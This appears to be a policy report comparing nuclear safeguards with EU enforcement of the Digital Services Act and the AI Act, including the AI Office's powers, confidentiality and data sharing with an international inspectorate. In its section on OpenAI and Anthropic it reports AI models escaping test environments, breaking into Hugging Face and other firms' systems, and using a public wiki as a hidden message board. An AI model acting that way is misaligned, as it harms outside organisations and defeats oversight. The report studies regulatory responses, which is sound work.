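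The third breach was X's treatment of researchers who wanted public data. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks inside it.

Fabbri notes that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of this evidence without confidential access. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the Commission can use its stronger powers. His account does not suggest that the Commission had to search X's offices or examine its algorithms. He thinks that harder cases, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, may require tools the Commission did not use here.

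X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. In July 2026 the Commission accepted corrective measures X had proposed, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

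KPMG counted 58 requests for information under the Act, which had led to 15 investigations. Only three of these had ended by the time of its study, one with the fine on X and two with binding commitments from the platforms. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

Cases about how a platform manages its risks take longer. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026. It relied on public evidence, Meta's answers and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The December 2025 fine against X left the question of risk management open.

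### Grok and the missing risk assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on the platform.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a new case on whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching the new functions. On the same day, the Commission extended its 2023 investigation of X's recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Grok case was still open in early December 2026.

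Vergnolle found that X's first three annual risk reports did not mention Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that X's newest report does discuss AI-generated intimate images, but mostly as something that people make elsewhere and bring to X.

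An auditor who checks a risk report line by line can still miss a product that the platform left out, just as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared programme. Grok was public, so users and journalists could find the images without special access. They would have had much more trouble finding problems in a system that the company used only internally.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

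The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in April 2023, gives the Commission scientific help in looking beyond platforms' reports. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with the department that enforces the Digital Services Act. Its main task is to help the regulator assess whether platforms' algorithms meet the risk duties, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*. The centre draws on its own specialists and outside experts, and at its launch it planned to host visiting fellows, according to SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*.

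The Centre's staff can review a platform's documents, analyse data the platform supplies, or test the service with simulated accounts. Solarova and colleagues recommend using simulated accounts in audits too, and give the ban on showing profiling-based advertisements to children as an example.

Suppose testers create 200 accounts with a stated age of 15. For a week, they use half the accounts to watch football videos and the other half to watch cooking videos. They then watch the same new videos on all 200 accounts, so those videos cannot explain any difference in the advertisements. If football boots make up 12% of the advertisements in the first group and 2% in the second, the testers can conclude, without asking the platform for information, that it is probably using the accounts' histories to choose advertisements.

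The Centre's contribution to particular cases is hard to judge because the Commission keeps its investigation files closed. The trials of X's advertising archive are the kind of work the Centre was set up to do, but Fabbri credits them to the Commission in general. The Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 that TikTok's feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos also concerns behaviour that could be measured with simulated accounts.

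### Where the evidence is independent

Euratom's inspectors also read the operator's accounts, but they can check them by weighing the drums of nuclear material. A platform's risk assessment, by contrast, is the platform's own opinion, and the auditor often checks only whether the platform followed a sensible procedure in forming it. When the Commission demands internal data, the platform's engineers usually extract it, so the data is not independent evidence until someone has authenticated it or compared it with another source.

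The Centre's tests can provide independent evidence about what a service does to its users. Simulated accounts record the videos and advertisements that appear, and testers can time how long an archive takes to respond. The French advertising study comes closest to nuclear accounting because it compared the advertisements X said it had shown with those users had received, much as Euratom can compare a fuel plant's shipping figures with the figures of the reactor that bought the fuel.

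Small tests of this kind are good at finding large failures. If an archive leaves out 42% of advertisements, a random sample of five has a 93% chance of including at least one that is missing. If it leaves out only 1%, testers need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. Random sampling is also harder here than in a store of drums, because nobody outside the platform has a full list of the advertisements it has shown.

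Simulated accounts have other limits. A platform that recognised them could treat them differently from real users. Such accounts also cannot show why an algorithm behaves as it does, or test a feature the company has not released. For that, the Commission would need its powers under Articles 69 and 72, and staff who could tell whether the code and data they were shown were the ones the platform used.

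## 2024 to 2026: the EU AI Office gets and uses its powers

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules have taken effect in stages. Firms that provide general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office could only talk to them about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models, and the Commission can order changes and impose fines.

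Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What developers have to do

Most providers of general-purpose models have four duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model
- to give firms that build products on the model the information they need
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
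- to publish a summary of the data used in training

Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

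The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100-day run on ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass that total on its 29th day. According to the text of the Act published by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group.

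A compute threshold is practical because developers plan their training runs, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before they know what it can do. But developers calculate the figure themselves, and because the Act does not require a meter on the chips, the AI Office has to rely on that figure unless other evidence contradicts it.

The Act describes the duties only in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A firm that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

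The Commission has said that it will place more trust in firms that sign the code, and that other firms can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. It must also take a firm's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Euratom could get lighter inspection from the IAEA by showing that its safeguards worked, whereas an AI developer gets some of the same benefit by promising to follow the code.

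### From dialogue to evaluation

The Act's main enforcement powers over models are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines).

The AI Office's first tool of choice is a less formal "technical compliance dialogue" about how a provider assesses and reduces risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission said that these dialogues would continue after August 2026, and that the Office might use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

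The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation, the training-data summary and other evidence of compliance. A firm that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a firm does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. Article 101, however, does not mention a second request.

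If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The simplest way to examine a model is through an application programming interface (API), which lets another program send the model questions and receive its answers. An evaluator with only API access cannot easily tell whether the provider has put a filter in front of the model, or whether customers get the same version. Article 92 therefore also lets the Commission request other technical access, including source code.

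The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret. A developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

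Commission staff can do the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, either through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas platforms under the Digital Services Act hire their own auditors.

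On paper, this is stronger access than the Commission needed in its case against X. An evaluator with the weights can run the model repeatedly without the provider watching. But the evaluator still has to confirm that the provider's product uses the same weights, for example by giving the product and the evaluator's copy the same questions and comparing the answers.

### Corrective measures and fines

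Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That condition does not apply to a restriction or recall, but any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

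The Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

A recall would work best for a model that customers reach through the provider's servers, because the provider can switch off access. It would achieve much less for a model whose weights are public, since the provider cannot delete other people's copies.

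In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can act on an apparent breach before completing a full investigation. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The current text of Article 101 applies the same ceiling to firms that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for these cases.

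The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The European Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

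### No right to enter a data centre

None of the four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or a data centre, and neither does the implementing regulation. Euratom inspectors and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act both have that power:

| | Euratom over nuclear operators | Commission over the largest platforms | Commission over AI model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes | Yes | No |
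| Routine outside checks | Regular inspections | Yearly audit by a firm the platform hires | None in the Act |
| Direct examination | Inspectors measure material | Access to databases and algorithms | Access to weights, source code and hosting systems |
| Fines | None | Up to 6% of turnover | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |

"Access to the infrastructure" more naturally means a login than a visit, because the regulation refers to access that the provider supplies through technical means and tools. A provider could invite officials to work at its offices. If it refused access, the Commission could fine it but could not have national authorities secure entry for its officials, as they must for a Euratom inspector.

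National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections under Article 75, which concerns AI systems such as a finished chatbot. Officials might use it to enter a developer's offices and check the chatbot, but it does not give them a right to inspect a training run.

The powers also apply only to the provider. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, these four articles do not oblige the cloud company to tell the Office what ran on them. The Office could examine a model it knew about in great detail, but it has no direct way to find out whether the same chips had trained another. IAEA inspectors had a similar difficulty in Iraq before 1991.

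### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, which fits Mätzler's date. Boursorama reported the requests on 1 September in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

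The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and required more than 30 firms to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The copyright requests went to firms that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv. The Commission asked how developers protected their models and buildings to stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release.

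*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions included whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that most requests went to firms outside these informal talks. The Office was therefore not necessarily satisfied with the firms it left out of the first round.

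Mätzler thinks the requests show that the Office expects firms to have used the preparatory year to work out whether their models posed systemic risk, write their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or find another way to comply. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from firms that build on others' models.

The whistleblower channel may matter more than it seems. A developer answers a request with its own account of its practices, much as a platform writes its own risk assessment. An employee who knows the account is wrong can give the Office a reason to look further, which is especially useful to an inspector without a right of entry.

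### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office's first big inquiry concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs and using websites. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

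Another incident tested the duty to report without undue delay. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks before the public did. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty.

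On 11 September Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the Hugging Face and Claude incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both firms formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

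In November the Commission was seeking more details. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a spokesperson's description of the questions:

- How many incidents had there been?
- Where had they affected the EU?
- How had the firms changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response?
- What did they know about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor?

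The Commission knew about these incidents because the firms had disclosed them, and in its first question it had to ask the same firms whether there were others. A company that had been broken into could also report it, but only if it had noticed the break-in and could trace it to an AI developer.

By December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

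Opening proceedings would be a significant step, because the Commission does so when it is considering a fine. It can ask questions or evaluate a model without them. A decision could still be a long way off. The Commission fined X almost 26 months after sending it the first formal request. At that pace, a request sent in October 2026 would lead to a fine in December 2028, by which time both developers would probably have replaced the models several times.

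### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts much research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

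Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the tests outside the Act. They argue that the incidents happened while developers were testing their models, and that legislators chose to regulate products without interfering with laboratory work. If the Commission could apply the Act's duties to any test that went wrong, they say, the exemption would protect only research that caused no trouble, and developers might become less willing to run demanding safety tests or disclose the results.

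The people who spoke to Bloomberg made the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because at least some of its duties begin before release. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about a model while they are still training it.

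Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the models entered systems belonging to Hugging Face and other companies. The Act's definition weakens the argument that this counted as such testing. It describes a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and the developers had not intended their models to enter other organisations' systems.

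Much may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market. If it was, the pre-market exemption would not remove it from the Act, and the provider would have had to manage the risks of further development. If it was not, the case for the exemption is much stronger. The Commission would then have to rely on the provider's duties for its other models, or argue that the duty to control development risks overrides the exemption.

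The public record does not settle this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two involved in the Hugging Face break-in. That weakens an argument based purely on research, but a flagship's test version may differ from the one on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

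The Commission seems to have the better argument about models already on the market but the weaker one about models that had never left the laboratory, and no court has yet decided the question. If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, a developer could test a very capable model for months before release, and the AI Office might have no power to intervene until after an accident. Even then, it might have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

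### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a reply that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two figures for the unit may differ because of different dates or ways of counting.

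If evaluating a model took six people three months, a unit of 36 working on nothing else could complete 24 evaluations a year. But the same staff also have to read incident reports, hold dialogues with providers and follow new research. If those tasks took two-thirds of their time, they could complete eight. That might be enough to examine the main model from each leading developer once a year, but not every new version.

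Christoph thinks the Office has far too few resources for its responsibilities, and says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. By comparison, he says, the Commission's Digital Services Act team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases to draw on. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current number. The 2026 omnibus has given the Office more work by extending its authority over chatbots and other systems.

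A second complaint is about what the staff can check. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including how much compute a developer used and the results of its own tests. They also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond requests for information to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

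The Commission responds that the Office had established the structures and skills it needed for enforcement before August 2026, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports its work. By 10 September ENISA was testing two of the most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

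The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their specialities include model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring compute. The Commission says they held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself.

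This outside help addresses the complaint about lack of expertise better than the one about too few staff. Most panel members have jobs at universities, and others work for public bodies, research groups or civil society organisations, so they cannot replace full-time evaluators. ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, can test whether a model is good at hacking but is less obviously suited to checking a developer's compute figures.

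The shortage of staff may partly explain why the Office began with requests for information, which take much less work than an evaluation. But the law also encourages starting with requests, because one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that a request has not produced enough information. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could prove insufficient, and the Office would then have to decide whether to assign several of its 40 or so specialists to testing one company's model.

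## Confidential firm data: from nuclear plants to AI models

An evaluation can give the AI Office a developer's source code and even its model weights. A global inspectorate would want the Office's findings, and the developer would want to know who else might see its secrets. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because a uranium plant also contains designs that competitors and foreign governments want.

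The IAEA's agreement with Euratom, *INFCIRC/193* (1973), allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It can, however, give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for safeguards, but only as much as the work requires. It can also publish summaries of nuclear stocks if the Board decides to and the states concerned or Euratom agree.

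The Europeans can also protect secrets by rejecting individual inspectors and keeping sensitive designs on the Commission's premises. But they cannot use these rights to withhold what the IAEA needs, and the designs must stay available for the IAEA to examine again.

The Quadripartite Agreement has nearly the same rules for Argentina and Brazil. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, either state can ask for a sensitive design to stay on its own premises or ABACC's, and the states approve IAEA inspectors through ABACC. The agreement also mentions the IAEA's duty "to preserve technological secrets", which Brazil relied on in 2004.

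### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

In the early 2000s Brazil was building a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium to 5% for its power reactors. Its navy had designed the centrifuges, and Brazil did not want foreign inspectors to see them. Brazil said the centrifuges had a commercial advantage because they used two magnetic bearings instead of one.

One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next. If each stage raised the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest by 30%, natural uranium would need about eight stages to reach 5% and another 20 to reach 90%, which is weapon-grade. An operator could therefore use the same machines to make reactor fuel or bomb material by changing the pipes between them.

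According to *Basic aspects of a safeguard approach for a gaseous diffusion enrichment plant* (1997), inspectors worry that an annual stocktake could miss a change at a centrifuge plant, because the plant holds little uranium at any moment and settles quickly into a new arrangement. The paper recommends unannounced inspections, or something equivalent, to recheck the design.

Surprise inspections made Brazil's secrecy problem worse. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil feared it could not cover the sensitive parts within two hours of the inspectors' arrival, so it wanted to keep them covered permanently. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to make sure nobody could divert material or enrich it too far.

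ABACC had dealt with the question first. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004), its secretariat agreed with Brazil in September 2003 on a way to inspect the plant. The commission then asked a group of specialists to review the plan, and in April 2004 it approved the extra measures they recommended.

That same month, IAEA inspectors arrived at Resende and could not see many of the centrifuge components. Brazil's foreign ministry said in a statement published by Agência Brasil (2004) that inspections had to provide effective control over the nuclear material while protecting Brazil's technology. It added that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures. ABACC's acceptance did not settle the matter, because the IAEA had to be able to reach its own conclusion.

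Talks with the IAEA resumed in Vienna in September. On 19 October three IAEA experts visited the plant. A Brazilian official explained in Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) that they were checking whether it matched the design information Brazil had sent. The experts could see the pipes and valves, but panels hid the other components. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004), the head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access".

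In November the IAEA and ABACC tested a method based on photographs and used it to verify the design of the first cascade without seeing the centrifuges. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle on 25 November. He said it would allow credible inspections and protect Brazil's commercial secrets, as the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports.

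In the apparent compromise that Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The plan also called for more surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. The two inspectorates also took dust samples and watched builders lay the concrete on which later centrifuges would stand.

Inspectors can get good evidence on whether Brazil was enriching uranium beyond 5% without seeing the centrifuges' bearings. They can see how the machines are connected and what goes in and comes out, and the dust would probably reveal higher enrichment.

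But the panels could also hide things Brazil had other reasons to conceal. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuge design came from, and pointed to the 1996 arrest in Brazil of a former employee of a German centrifuge firm. Squassoni and Fite treat claims of foreign technology as persistent rumours, and Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian. The compromise could not settle the question of origin, because the safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, not where machines come from.

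ABACC made the compromise easier to reach. The talks were based on its approach, and it worked with Brazil on a procedure for unannounced inspections. But the IAEA accepted an arrangement 14 months after ABACC had, and only after testing it at the plant.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, they must protect:

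- trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Trade secret protection has exceptions, for example when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may request only data that they strictly need for their work under the AI Act. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The 2026 omnibus left these rules unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

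Some lawyers think these rules give firms too much protection. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that firms could delay enforcement because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while the authorities have to show that disclosure is strictly necessary. The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines partly addresses this concern. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can make a firm justify each claim by a deadline, and may treat the information as not confidential if the firm does not.

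### Would a global inspectorate qualify?

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, consistent with relevant international and trade agreements, and covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

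An AI regulator in Japan could meet these conditions. A global inspectorate could meet most of them, but it would probably fall outside the wording because it would not be an authority of any one country. Article 2(4) of the Act names international organisations separately from public authorities in third countries, and the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad also name both, so legislators evidently knew how to include international organisations when they wanted to.

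Under Article 78(5), the recipient of confidential information must be a regulator from a third country. A lawyer for the inspectorate could point out that the article allows "multilateral" confidentiality arrangements, but that word describes the arrangement and does not change who may receive the information. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to exchange information across borders but does not create a new one.

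The AI Office could instead send a file to several national regulators, which would pass it to the inspectorate if their arrangements allowed. More people would then have copies of the file, which developers fear.

A treaty would be a better solution. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws, so a treaty could authorise transfers even if Article 78 stayed as it is. It would need to:

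- name the inspectorate as a recipient
- let the AI Office collect data for global verification as well as for enforcing the AI Act
- set limits on how long each side keeps the data
- forbid the inspectorate to use the data for other purposes or pass it to governments
- settle who is liable if a secret leaks

Without a rule on keeping data, the AI Office might obtain a training log in March, close its case in September and delete the log. If the inspectorate asked about the same training run the following January, the Office would no longer have the log to share.

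Adding "or international organisations" to Article 78(5) would be simpler but achieve only the first item on the list. The Office could still refuse, because the paragraph provides only that it "may" exchange information. Euratom's agreement with the IAEA obliges it to report.

### How other regulators share secrets

The Digital Services Act has no equivalent of Article 78(5). The rule in Prighter's *Article 84* forbids officials, auditors and outside experts to disclose professional secrets, except through exchanges under the Act's enforcement chapter. The information-sharing system in Prighter's *Article 85* connects the Commission, the national coordinators and their joint board, and other authorities can get access if they need it for their work under the Act. Neither article mentions foreign regulators. Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), makes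 it an offence for staff of the Irish regulator to break the secrecy rule without a reasonable excuse.

The Commission supervises ChatGPT under both laws. A treaty on AI verification that covered only files collected under the AI Act would therefore miss some of what the Commission knows about OpenAI.

Competition authorities have more experience of sharing evidence abroad. Under the EU's 1991 agreement with the United States, neither side has to hand over information that its own law protects. In practice the Commission needs a firm's written permission, called a waiver, before it can share the firm's confidential documents. Merging companies often agree because they want both authorities to decide quickly and consistently, but a firm that suspects the evidence will be used against it has much less reason to do so.

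The EU's agreement with Switzerland, in force since December 2014, lets their competition authorities share some evidence without the firm's permission. Both authorities must be investigating the same or related conduct. The one that wants the evidence must ask in writing, and the other can refuse. The requesting authority may use the evidence only to enforce competition law in that matter. Neither may pass on what a firm revealed in a leniency application (a confession in return for a lower fine) or in settlement talks, unless the firm consents in writing.

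A global AI inspectorate could not depend on waivers, since a developer with something to hide would refuse to grant one. The Swiss agreement is a better model, but it allows information to be shared only when both sides have a case open, and the inspectorate would need information before anyone suspected a breach.

Medicines regulators share information more routinely. The European Medicines Agency and the Commission have confidentiality arrangements with regulators in countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada. The recipient promises to keep the information secret and shows that it has the legal power to do so. Since 2017, the American regulator has been able to send its European counterparts full factory inspection reports, including trade secrets.

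In 2015 the agency and the Commission made a similar arrangement with the World Health Organization, covering information on the safety, quality and effectiveness of certain medicines. This is the closest precedent for an AI inspectorate because the recipient is an international organisation. But patents often protect a medicine even after its data leaks, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model at once.

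The AI Office could not make a binding agreement of this kind alone. The Commission concluded the 1991 competition agreement by itself, but in 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that it had no power to do so. The Council had to approve the agreement the following year.

### Four ways to share AI data

A treaty would also have to specify how the AI Office shares information with the inspectorate. The office could send complete files, only its own conclusions, or digests, which are short codes computed from files. It could also let inspectors read files in Brussels.

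| Method | What the inspectorate can verify | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | Anything the files contain, using its own tools | Everything in them, including a working model if it receives the weights |
| Conclusions only | That the AI Office reached them | Little, apart from any weakness or plan that a conclusion mentions |
| Reading on site | The contents of the files its inspectors choose | Ideas that a reader can remember or write down |
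| Digests | That a file has not changed since someone computed its digest | Almost nothing, if the digest is made properly |

Raw files allow the most thorough checks but are the most dangerous to share. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the inspectorate collected weights from every leading developer, a single break-in could expose them all.

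If the inspectorate received only the AI Office's conclusions, it would be like the IAEA accepting Euratom's list of drums without weighing any. It could compare the Office's conclusions with those of other regulators, but it could not reach an independent conclusion about a European model.

Reading on site protects weights well, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. It protects a one-page training method much less well. Brazil had the same problem with its bearings. An engineer might learn enough by looking at them, so Brazil hid them behind panels instead of relying on a rule against copying. A developer could similarly black out a few lines of a document, as long as inspectors could confirm that the hidden lines did not affect their question.

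The Commission's 2026 regulation already has detailed rules for outsiders who read confidential files. When the Commission accuses a provider, the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file, which may contain other firms' secrets. The Commission must know their names in advance and can make them read the documents on its premises. They may not tell their client what they read or use it for anything other than the case. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. The staff of a global inspectorate could work under similar terms.

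A digest is the output of a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can recover the file from the digest, and finding a second file with the same digest is practically impossible.

A developer could keep 1,000 daily logs of its training runs and send the inspectorate a digest of each log as it is made. Later, the inspectorate's staff would pick 30 logs at random, read them in Brussels, and recompute their digests to compare with those sent earlier. If the developer had rewritten 100 logs after sending the digests, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one rewritten log. The AI Office could also delete a log, as Article 78 requires, and still recognise it if the developer produced it again.

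A digest can reveal a file's contents if the file has few possible versions. If a file contained only a model's total training compute, rounded to two significant figures and between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, there would be 180 possible files. Anyone could compute all 180 digests and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the digest and revealing that number only to inspectors.

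Digests cannot show that a log was true when it was written. A developer that recorded false figures from the start would pass every comparison, so the inspectorate would also need evidence from outside the log, such as technical checks on chips.

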